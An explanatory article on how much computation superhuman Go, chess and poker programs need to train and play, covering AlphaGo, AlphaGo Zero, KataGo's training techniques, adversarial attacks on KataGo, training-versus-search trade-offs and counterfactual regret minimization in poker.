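Go players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Both Go and chess are far too large to search to the end. Go has 10^170 possible positions, according to Google DeepMind (2026). The games differ more in the number of moves available in each position, which *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts at about 250 in Go and 35 in chess.

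Even with perfect move ordering, an alpha-beta search 12 half-moves deep would have to examine 250⁶, or 244 trillion, Go positions. At Deep Blue's 200 million positions per second, that would take two weeks per move, compared with nine seconds for the same search in chess.

Chess engines later searched fewer positions by skipping unpromising moves, but this requires a quick way to tell which positions are good. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a useful first estimate. In Go, all stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive and how much territory it helps to surround. Programmers never found a simple formula for calculating that value.

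The best Go programs before AlphaGo used rollouts instead. To judge a position, the program quickly played the game from there to the end with partly random moves and recorded the winner. It averaged the results of many rollouts to get a rough evaluation. Rollouts combined with Monte Carlo tree search brought programs to strong amateur level. Pachi, the strongest open-source program of the time, ran 100,000 rollouts per move.

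### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy network on about 30 million positions from the online games of strong amateurs, and the network predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. DeepMind then improved a copy of the network through self-play, and the copy won 85% of its games against Pachi without using search. The value network learned to predict the winner from another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

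During a game, AlphaGo's tree search evaluated each new position in two ways. The value network estimated the winner on a graphics processor, while an ordinary processor ran one fast rollout. The position's score was the average of the two results.

To choose its path down the tree, the search added a bonus to each move's average result, which was on a scale from −1 to +1. The bonus was

bonus = c × P × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

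Here P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1.1 and the program has visited a position 100 times:

| Move | P | Visits | Average result | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| B | 10% | 4 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The program visits B next because it has hardly examined B. A move with a probability of 0.1% would get a bonus of only 0.01 even before its first visit, so the search ignores most of the 250 legal moves. In its first match against a professional, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

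Silver and colleagues measured what each part contributed by removing it. All of these versions ran on one machine with five seconds per move:

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 2890 |
| No value network | 2416 |
| No rollouts | 2177 |
| Simpler move predictor instead of the policy network | 2077 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1517 |

The strongest rival program, Crazy Stone, was rated 1929. Rollouts added more than 700 points to AlphaGo's rating, so its 2015 value network was not yet accurate enough to replace them.

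### The hardware of each version

DeepMind named two versions of AlphaGo after their opponents. AlphaGo Fan beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, although he won two of five informal games played at a faster pace. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol. By January 2017, AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

The ratings in this table come from tournaments with five seconds per move. The first is from the 2016 paper, and the others are from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017). AlphaGo Fan is rated 3140 in the earlier paper and 3144 in the later one, so the two scales are close.

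| Version | Playing hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo on a single machine (October 2015) | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2890 |
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | 48 TPUs, many machines | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | 4 TPUs, one machine | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 4 TPUs, one machine | 5185 |

News reports gave other figures for the Lee Sedol match. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* gave 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, which it took from the 2016 paper's description of the October 2015 cluster. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* described AlphaGo's hardware as 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, which is the single-machine version. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* cites The Economist for 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, which match the largest set-up in the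 2016 paper's test of how AlphaGo's strength grew with more hardware.

The people who built the system, however, reported that AlphaGo ran on TPUs against Lee. Jouppi wrote this in May 2016 in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip*, and the 2017 paper states that 48 TPUs replaced the GPUs. The paper gives no CPU count for this version, but it probably used many, because AlphaGo Lee still used rollouts, which the earlier cluster ran on CPUs.

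The October 2015 cluster won 77% of its games against the single machine. White's 7.5 bonus points rule out draws, so the win rate can go straight into the Elo formula:

d = 400 × log₁₀(0.77 / 0.23) = 210

The published ratings differ by 250 points because they also depend on games against other opponents. Allowing for the margin of error, the win rate could be from 70% to 82%, which corresponds to a lead of about 150 to 260 points. The cluster had 25 times as many CPUs and 22 times as many GPUs, or about four and a half doublings. If the lead was about 210 points, each doubling added about 47, close to the 45 that Stockfish 11 gained at high speed.

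Adding still more hardware hardly helped. The set-up with 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs was rated only 28 points above AlphaGo Fan, the cluster that played Fan Hui. On the single machine, cutting the GPUs from eight to two lowered the rating by 152 points, though cutting them to one lowered it by 709. AlphaGo Zero was about 2,000 points stronger than AlphaGo Fan and used four TPUs instead of 176 GPUs. Chip counts are only a rough measure of computation, because a TPU runs neural networks faster than a GPU of that time. But AlphaGo Zero was also more than 1,400 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which used twelve times as many TPUs.

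### Why AlphaGo Zero needed less computation

AlphaGo Zero replaced separate policy and value networks with one network that had two outputs, so each new position needed only one evaluation. It was a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, making very deep networks easier to train. The final AlphaGo Zero had 40 residual blocks, while AlphaGo Lee's networks had 12 convolutional layers.

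Silver and colleagues measured the effect of these changes by training four networks on the same games and giving each the same search. Switching to a residual network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added about 600 more. Merging saved computation, but the researchers think it mattered more that one network had to learn features useful for both tasks.

The new network evaluated positions accurately enough that the program no longer needed rollouts, which had occupied most of the cluster's CPUs. Dropping rollouts in 2015 would have lowered the program's rating by 700 points.

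The training method also reduced the need for search. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and improved by imitating its own search:

1. The program plays against itself, with 1,600 visits per move, which take about 0.4 seconds.
2. For each position, it records how the search divided its visits among the moves, and who won the game.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict both.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

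Apart from a small penalty for large weights, training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the game's result (+1 or −1), v is the network's prediction of it, π is each move's share of the visits, and p is the network's probability for that move. Suppose the network gives a move 20%, but the search spends 60% of its visits on it. Training then moves the network's figure towards 60%. The next search starts from this better guess and can spend its visits on finding further improvements.

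This is similar to the distillation behind Stockfish's network, except that the larger system is the same network plus a search. By the end of training, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3055 when it played the move with the highest probability without searching, and 5185 with search.

With a single evaluation per move, the network came within 89 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan, which had searched on 176 GPUs. By the Elo formula, it would score about 37% against AlphaGo Fan. Search added 2,130 points, which implies that the network alone would win only about one in 200,000 games against the version with search. That is too rare to measure directly, so the estimate has to rely on results against programs of intermediate strength.

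### From DeepMind to home computers

DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi in a program called AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change a position's value. That isn't true in chess or shogi, so AlphaZero didn't use it. The rest of the method stayed largely the same, with one network, a tree search without rollouts, and training on the search's choices.

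DeepMind didn't release AlphaZero's networks, but it had published enough detail for others to build their own. Volunteers trained Leela Zero over several years on their own computers, and Facebook trained ELF OpenGo in its data centres. Both projects published their code and networks, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could run them.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked between 3rd and 30th in the world. It used 80,000 visits per move. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) found that ELF makes 16,000 visits in 7.5 to 9 seconds on one V100, a data-centre graphics card. At that speed, 80,000 visits take about 40 seconds, so one card was enough to beat top professionals at a normal tournament pace.

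Wu's own program, KataGo, is also free and took far less computation to train. Wu ran three matches of 400 games between KataGo and ELF on a single V100:

| Limit per move | KataGo's wins | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 visits each | 239 | 69 ± 36 |
| About 9 seconds | 246 | 81 ± 36 |
| About 7.5 seconds | 254 | 96 ± 37 |

KataGo's network is the same size as ELF's, so the gain comes from using that capacity better. Some of its layers combine information from the whole board, whereas ordinary convolutional layers can only pass it from neighbour to neighbour. In training, the network also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the network can then learn which corner it was, rather than only that the game was lost.

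### How much search does it take to pass the best humans?

Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of a 2022 KataGo network with different amounts of search. They used the scale of a website that ranks professional players, on which the world's best player was then rated 3845.

| Visits per move | Estimated rating | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 2738 | Weak professional |
| 8 | 3063 | Top 500 in the world |
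| More than 128 | Above 3845 | Superhuman |
| 512 | 4500 | 655 points above the best human |

These figures rest on a chain of comparisons. It starts from ELF's 20–0 result and the assumption that ELF at 80,000 visits would win at least 90% of its games against the best human. Twenty wins are consistent with a true win rate as low as 83%, which would lower the starting point by about 120 points. ELF was then compared with an early KataGo network, and that network with the 2022 one, partly by extrapolation. The result could easily be off by a few hundred points. An error of that size matters at 128 visits but much less at 512. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 3055 without search suggests that the estimates may be too low. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for a stronger KataGo network from December 2023 at only 64 visits.

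A home graphics card reaches these visit counts almost at once. Wang and colleagues report that 10 million visits take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, or fewer than about 2,800 per second. Even at 1,000 per second, 128 visits would take about an eighth of a second and 512 about half a second.

Published measurements for phones are hard to find, but the speed can be roughly estimated from the size of the network. One evaluation of the 2022 network takes 33.4 billion arithmetic operations, so 128 visits take about 4.3 trillion. A phone that sustained half a trillion operations per second would need about nine seconds. Superhuman Go on a phone therefore looks feasible but slow, though the real speed depends on how well the program uses the phone's graphics processor.

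A larger network can be the better choice for a weak machine. By the same estimates, an earlier and smaller KataGo network is rated about 3560 with 1,600 visits per move. Each evaluation takes 7.1 billion operations, for a total of 11 trillion per move. The larger network plays better with well under half as many operations, because it learned more in training and needs only a twelfth as many visits.

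### Is KataGo really superhuman?

A rating above the best human's reflects results against opponents who are trying to play good Go. Wang and colleagues instead trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but had no access to its weights.

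The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, when the computer scoring rules gave the adversary more points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the version with the new rule, lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones around a smaller group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its winning chances at over 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often just one move before. With 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs to be superhuman, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this adversary.

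By the Elo formula, that result puts the adversary more than 600 points above KataGo. But the adversary loses to amateurs, who easily see the threat to the ring. Elo ratings can't describe this, because they assume that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones, and beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Others have since used the trick to beat several more programs, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

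More search helps only a little. KataGo still lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits per move, a search that takes a home computer over an hour.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One was nine rounds of training in which KataGo and an adversary took turns adapting to each other. The other was a new program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case convolutional layers caused the weakness.

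| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The table doesn't show which defence is strongest, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. But each defence failed against a newly trained adversary, and every attack in the table used rings. Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack against the December 2023 network, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse against deeper search.

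The defences did make attacks harder. A fresh adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The vision transformer's failure suggests that convolutional layers aren't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to learn to judge these rings.

KataGo on a home computer should beat any professional who plays normal Go, but it could still lose to someone who has learned the ring attack, even if it ran in a data centre.

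## Has the cost of training a superhuman player fallen too?

A home computer can play superhuman Go because someone else has already trained the network. Training a network to a given level of play has become far cheaper. Facebook used about 2,000 graphics cards for two weeks to train ELF OpenGo. In June 2019, KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo after training for 19 days on about 27 cards of the same type. In 2026, a similar method produced a probably superhuman chess program for $43 in rented hardware. But the best networks have become more expensive to train, because KataGo's developers and volunteers kept training for much longer.

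### AlphaZero, ELF and KataGo compared

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero learned Go using 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play games against itself and 16 newer ones to train the network. It passed AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours and trained for 13 days in all. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's attempt to reproduce that result with 2,000 V100 cards for self-play and eight for training. The run took 16 days, but the team chose its final network from about two days before the end.

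For AlphaZero and ELF, the table counts only the chips used for self-play. A GPU-year or TPU-year is one chip of that type running for a year.

| Run | Chips | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, until it passed AlphaGo Lee | 5,000 TPUs | 30 hours | 17 TPU-years |
| AlphaZero, full run | 5,000 TPUs | 13 days | 178 TPU-years |
| ELF, until superhuman | 2,000 V100s | 9 days | 49 GPU-years |
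| ELF, final network | 2,000 V100s | 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo, June 2019 | About 27 V100s | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

Wu gives a much lower figure for AlphaZero, about 41 TPU-years, which corresponds to three days on 5,000 TPUs instead of 13.

Wu's often-quoted 50-fold reduction in training compute compares KataGo with ELF. ELF used 74 GPU-years and KataGo used 1.4, a factor of 53. Both projects used V100s, so none of the reduction comes from faster chips. Wu also estimated how many network evaluations each project's self-play needed, adjusted for network size, and again got a factor of about 50. The two programs are close in strength, with KataGo slightly ahead.

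No one can make an equally good comparison with AlphaZero, because DeepMind never released it and it may have been the stronger player. A first-generation TPU runs a network about as fast as a Titan V, a graphics card from the same generation as the V100, so AlphaZero's full training run took very roughly 130 times as much computing as KataGo's.

The comparison with ELF may also exaggerate the improvement. Against Leela Zero, the volunteer project, Wu found only a roughly tenfold reduction in computation, an estimate limited by missing data and bugs in Leela Zero's early training. Still, Leela Zero seems to have learned more efficiently than ELF, perhaps because it trained over several years. A project that uses thousands of graphics cards at once to finish in two weeks has to use some of their capacity for coordination.

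### Where the 50-fold saving came from

KataGo played fewer games than ELF, searched less on each move and used smaller networks for part of the run.

KataGo played 4.2 million games, about a quarter of the roughly 17 million ELF had played by the time of its final network. For most of its run, KataGo also averaged about 400 visits per move, a quarter of ELF's 1,600. Together, these differences mean that KataGo used about one-sixteenth as many network evaluations.

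KataGo also started with a small network and moved to larger ones after 0.75, 1.75 and 7.5 days. Wu estimates the cost of an evaluation as the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels (the features the network computes for each point on the board). The first network had 6 blocks and 96 channels, the last 20 blocks and 256 channels:

(20 × 256²) / (6 × 96²) = 24

An evaluation early in the run therefore took about a twenty-fourth as much compute as one at the end. Based on the dates of the switches, the average evaluation over the run took about 2.7 times less compute than it would have with the full-size network throughout. Multiplying 16 by 2.7 gives 43, reasonably close to 50 for such a rough calculation.

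KataGo learned as much with far less computation partly through careful engineering. Jane Street, the trading firm that supported the project, reports in its blog post *Updates and a New Run* that the first long run took a week, and that the second, after major bug fixes and small optimisations, passed it in just over three days on slightly less hardware. The rest of the savings came from changes to what the program searches and what the network learns to predict.

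### KataGo's training techniques

**Playout cap randomization** varies the amount of search from move to move. Each finished game gives the network only one result from which to learn who was winning, so many quick games are best for that. Learning which moves are good requires deep searches, because a shallow search mostly repeats the network's first choice. KataGo runs a full search on a random quarter of its moves and a fast one on the rest, and trains only on the fully searched positions.

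Suppose a game lasts 200 moves, a full search takes 1,000 visits and a fast one 200:

| | Every move searched fully | A quarter searched fully |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per game | 200,000 | 80,000 |
| Games for 1 million visits | 5 | 12.5 |
| Full searches for 1 million visits | 1,000 | 625 |

For the same computation the network gets 2.5 times as many game results, at the price of 37.5% fewer full searches.

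**Forced playouts and policy target pruning** help the program discover moves that it underrates. AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's move probabilities so that the search sometimes tries an unlikely move. If the first evaluation of that move looks bad, the search may never return to it, even if the move is good. KataGo therefore guarantees every move it has tried a minimum number of visits:

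minimum = √(2 × P × total visits)

P is the move's probability after adding noise. If P is 2%, the move gets at least √(2 × 0.02 × 1,000), or about six, of 1,000 visits. Most such moves are bad, and a network trained on all these visits would learn to recommend them. KataGo therefore subtracts the forced visits from the training data unless the search found the move good enough to justify them.

**Global pooling** lets KataGo's network combine information from the whole board. With ordinary layers alone, information needs 18 layers to cross the 19-by-19 board. A pooling layer calculates the average and maximum of a feature over all the points and makes both available at every point. This matters in Go because of ko, a rule against immediately repeating a position. A player who can't recapture a stone at once often first makes a threat elsewhere, so the right move in one corner can depend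 on the opposite corner.

KataGo's network learns to predict the opponent's next move, as well as the final score and the owner of each point. It doesn't need to predict the opponent's move to choose its own, but training on that prediction lets the network learn more from each game.

### Why predicting ownership teaches more than the result

Suppose Black has a large group in one corner, worth 20 of the board's 361 points, and the network gives Black an 85% chance of winning. White then kills the group and wins. If the network predicts only the winner, training corrects the 85% estimate downwards without identifying which part of the position the network misjudged, so the correction also weakens sound judgements about the rest of the board. The network needs many more games, in which similar corners die and the other areas differ, before it learns to evaluate such corners correctly.

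Now suppose that it also predicts who will own each point. It gave Black a 90% chance of owning each point in the corner, and it was right about the other 341 points with 95% confidence. The training error for a point is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gave to the actual owner:

| Area | Points | Probability given to the actual owner | Error per point | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
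| The corner | 20 | 10% | 2.30 | 46 |
| Rest of the board | 341 | 95% | 0.05 | 17 |

The corner makes up less than 6% of the board but 72% of the error (46 of about 64), so training concentrates on the misjudged group. Neighbouring points usually have the same owner, so one game provides fewer than 361 independent training signals.

*Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) also reports that learning territory speeds up training considerably, and that it helped Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Zero reach superhuman strength on limited hardware.

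### What each technique saved

Wu tested the techniques by removing them one at a time in training runs of about two days. The ratings apply only within this experiment.

| Removed technique | Rating after two days | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1329 | – |
| Playout cap randomization | 1242 | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts and pruning | 1276 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 1153 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1255 | 1.30 |
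| Predicting ownership and score | 1139 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and rules | 1168 | 1.55 |

Without global pooling, the program took two days to reach a rating of 1153. The complete version got there 1.6 times faster, in a day and a quarter.

The last two rows are specific to Go. Other games have no points to own at the end, but Wu thinks that whenever a result depends on several smaller events, predicting those events should help. The Go-specific inputs give the network the number of free points next to each group of stones, the areas that are permanently safe, and the places where a ladder (a long forced sequence of threats) would capture stones. The program also has two small rules about passing that shorten the end of the game.

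Multiplying the slowdowns gives 9.1, with a factor of 3.6 from the four general techniques and 2.6 from the two Go-specific ones. Wu suspects that 9.1 is too low, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. The figure also leaves out the benefit of starting with a small network, because all the test runs did so. Both effects could explain much of the gap between 9 and 50, but no one has had the hardware to repeat ELF's run with KataGo's methods added one by one.

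### A chess player for $43

In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) applied the same approach to chess on a much smaller budget, renting one machine with eight RTX 4070 SUPER cards, which are made for gaming PCs. The program started from random play and trained for 2.5 days, playing 3.25 million games. The run cost $43.20 at $0.72 per hour, not counting the many experiments that led to it. The finished network has 6.32 million parameters.

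| Searches per move | Benchmark rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1658 |
| 100 | 2456 |
| 1,000 | 2925 |
| 10,000 | 3114 |
| 100,000 | 3251 |

Braun estimates that 100,000 searches take less than five seconds on one of these cards.

The ratings come from 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, which could search only a fixed number of positions per move. Braun read a rating for each limit off a curve that another tester had published in 2021. The opponent in the last match searched 200,000 positions per move, which the curve puts at 3230. Braun's program won 25 games, drew 56 and lost 19, for a score of 53%, so its rating was

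3230 + 400 × log₁₀(0.53 / 0.47) = 3251

The match shows that Braun's program, with 100,000 searches, was about as strong as Stockfish 13 with 200,000 positions. The rating of 3251 is less certain, because its margin of error, 3206 to 3297, accounts for luck in the games but not for errors in the curve. At 100 searches per move, matches against two Stockfish opponents gave ratings 128 points apart.

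Braun's program is very probably stronger than any human. In Hippke's tests, the older Stockfish 8 had a rating of 2977 when searching only 137,000 positions per move, compared with Kasparov's peak of 2851. Stockfish 13 is much stronger and could search more positions. But Braun's program hasn't played against people, and subtracting a human rating from 3251 wouldn't reliably measure its lead over them.

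It is also well below the best engines. The top of the Stockfish 13 curve is roughly 400 points higher, and a recent phone can search 200,000 positions in about a second. More training of the same kind would not close that gap. When Braun continued the run for another nine hours, the average test rating rose by only three points.

AlphaZero's chess run took 45,000 TPU-hours (5,000 TPUs for nine hours), about 94 times the 480 GPU-hours of Braun's. The two runs can't be compared at equal strength, because AlphaZero passed a much harder test by beating the 2016 version of Stockfish running on 44 processor cores with hours of thinking time. Braun's cards are also several years newer than AlphaZero's TPUs.

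Braun's experiments also tested whether KataGo's general techniques work outside Go. The final version starts with a small network and uses global pooling, forced playouts with pruning, and a prediction of the opponent's reply. It doesn't mix fast and full searches. When Braun tried mixing searches of 150 and 600 visits, 43% of the computation went to fast searches of positions that the network would mostly not learn from. Chess games are shorter than Go games and their results are often clearer, so extra game results were less useful. The uneven searches also produced batches too small to keep the graphics cards busy.

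Reducing search work did not always make training much cheaper. One method stopped searches early, which cut search work by about 14% but shortened the training cycle by only 3%. The graphics cards ran games and trained the network at the same time, so most of the search work it removed had not been delaying the cycle.

### The best networks cost more than ever

KataGo's 2019 run used 513 V100 GPU-days. Its third run, which ended in June 2020, used 6,730 V100 GPU-days, according to Wang and colleagues. Volunteers have since continued training from that network on their own computers, according to KataGo's training site, and the project was still asking them to upgrade their software in April 2025.

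Wang and colleagues estimate that the strongest network of 2022 had taken at least 15,881 GPU-days. They couldn't measure the volunteers' contribution directly. Instead they compared the amount of training data. The 2022 network had learned from 2.90 billion positions and the 2020 one from 1.23 billion, so

6,730 × 2.90 / 1.23 ≈ 15,900

They call this a minimum because the volunteers used larger networks and more search per move, so each position should have taken more computation to produce.

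That is 44 GPU-years, 31 times the GPU time of the 2019 run and more than half of ELF's 74 GPU-years. But the GPU time needed to reach the 2019 level kept falling. According to KataGo's history of its runs, the third run passed the 19-day network after 12 to 14 days. It was using 28 GPUs at that stage, so this took 336 to 392 GPU-days instead of 513. The developers then continued the run for months to see how much stronger the program could get.

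### More training for less search

Extra training can make a program stronger, or it can let the program play equally well with less search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search extra training can replace in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex has simple rules and works on a board of any size. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so Jones could measure how far each network was from perfect play.

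Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and saved 2,800 versions of them. All the training took about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards. On the 9-by-9 board, a network could learn to play perfectly in just under three hours on one card. Before play became perfect, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points.

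Jones then let networks for the 9-by-9 board search between 1 and 512 positions per move. To keep the same playing strength, a program with ten times as much training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the playing compute. In relative units, these three programs would be equally strong:

| Training compute | Playing compute per move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 225 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 1 |

The exchange ends when the program looks at only one position per move, because no search is left to remove. Jones had expected playing compute to be much cheaper than training compute and was surprised that the two were so close. Jones reasons that a search during play has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's choices across all the positions that might arise.

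The exact rate of exchange between training and search may not hold in other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites experiments with Connect Four and Pentago in which strength grew with training compute in a similar way, but that result doesn't cover search. In Braun's chess tests, the gains from more search shrank quickly. Going from 100 to 1,000 searches added 469 points, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 added 137.

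KataGo provides a rough check of Jones's rate in Go. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2019 network has a rating of about 3560 with 1,600 visits per move. Interpolating between their figures suggests that the 2022 network would need about 35 visits to reach the same rating. Each of the newer network's evaluations takes twice as many operations, so it needs about 24 times less compute to play at that level. It used 31 times as much training compute, for which Jones's rate predicts a reduction of nearly 60 times. The two results are as close as one could expect, since the ratings could be off by hundreds of points and KataGo's methods had also improved.

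More searching doesn't always make up for a weaker network. Braun trained a second chess network, with one-thirteenth as many parameters, on positions from the first one's self-play. With 100,000 searches per move, the smaller network reached a rating of 2873, slightly below the larger network's rating with 1,000 searches.

### Who pays for the training

Whether extra training is worth the computation depends on how much people will use the program. Suppose training a program takes as much computation as choosing 1 million moves with it. At Jones's rate, ten times as much training would reduce the computation for each move to a fifteenth. The table gives the total computation for each version, with one move by the original program as the unit.

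| Moves played | Original training | Ten times the training |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.1 million | 10.0 million |
| 9.6 million | 10.6 million | 10.6 million |
| 100 million | 101 million | 16.7 million |

The savings during play make up for the extra training after 9.6 million moves, or about 240,000 games if the program makes 40 moves in each. No single owner will play that many games, but a million users would together reach that number of moves before each had finished one game.

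The people who save on hardware for playing usually didn't pay for the training. Facebook paid for ELF, sponsors and volunteers provided the computers for KataGo, and anyone can download the finished networks. Other developers can also build on this work, as Stockfish's developers did with Leela's data. A network that took 15,881 GPU-days to train and one that took 513 are both free to players, and the one trained for longer needs less hardware to play at the same strength. The fall in training costs matters more to people who want to build their own player. With AlphaZero's methods, that took a company with thousands of chips, but by 2026 one person could do it for chess with a rented machine.

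## How did poker programs get from a supercomputer to an ordinary server?

In January 2017, the program Libratus beat four of the world's best specialists in two-player poker, using 50 nodes (separate computers) of a supercomputer for each game. In 2019 its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker on a single node. The largest reduction in computing came from a way to look ahead without searching to the end of the hand. The two programs aren't a simple before-and-after comparison, because two-player and six-player poker are different tasks.

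### What hidden cards change

These programs all play Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up over four betting rounds. Players take turns to fold (give up the hand), call (match the last bet) or raise. In limit poker the rules fix the size of each bet, while in no-limit poker players may bet any amount up to all their chips.

A chess program can give a position a value from the board alone. In poker, the value also depends on what the players believe about each other's cards. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, the opponent bets another 100, and the player has a hand that beats only a bluff. Calling risks 100 chips to win 200:

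| Share of the opponent's bets that are bluffs | Average result of calling |
|---|---|
| 50% | +50 |
| 33% | 0 |
| 10% | −70 |

The cards and bets are the same in every row. The opponent's best bluffing rate depends in turn on how often the player calls, so neither side can work out its best move separately. Good players also have to mix their actions. Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that opponents would always fold to someone who bet only with the best possible hand.

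Most poker programs therefore aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, as long as the players alternate positions. A strategy's exploitability is how much it loses on average to a perfect opponent. Researchers measure both exploitability and win rates in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Professionals consider 50 mbb a sizable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb.

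### Learning from regret

Poker programs usually find such strategies with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). The program plays against itself, starting with random moves. After each round, it calculates how much better or worse each action would have done than the strategy it used, and adds the difference to that action's running total, called its regret. In the next round, it chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to their regret.

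A small game from Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, makes a convenient example. It is rock-paper-scissors, except that the winner gets two points instead of one if either player chose Scissors:

| Player's move | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

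The equilibrium is to play Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%. CFR starts with a third each. Both sides use the same strategy here, so the program's own average score is always 0 and each move's regret changes by the move's average payoff:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy in round 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average payoff | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| **Regret after round 1** | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
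| Strategy in round 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average payoff | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| **Regret after round 2** | +1/3 | +2/3 | −2 |
| Strategy in round 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

After the first update, only Rock has positive regret, so both sides play Rock. Paper would have beaten Rock, so after the second update the program plays Paper twice as often as Rock. The strategy keeps changing, but its average over all rounds approaches the equilibrium. After three rounds, the average is 56% Rock, 33% Paper and 11% Scissors.

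In poker, the program keeps separate totals for every decision a player might face. It also plays out the actions it didn't take, to determine where they would have led. It can do this because it has every player's strategy in self-play.

### Cepheus solves limit poker

In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta used CFR to solve two-player limit hold'em almost exactly. The computation behind their program, Cepheus, ran for 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 cores each, according to *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017). That is 900 core-years, or about 7.9 million core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour).

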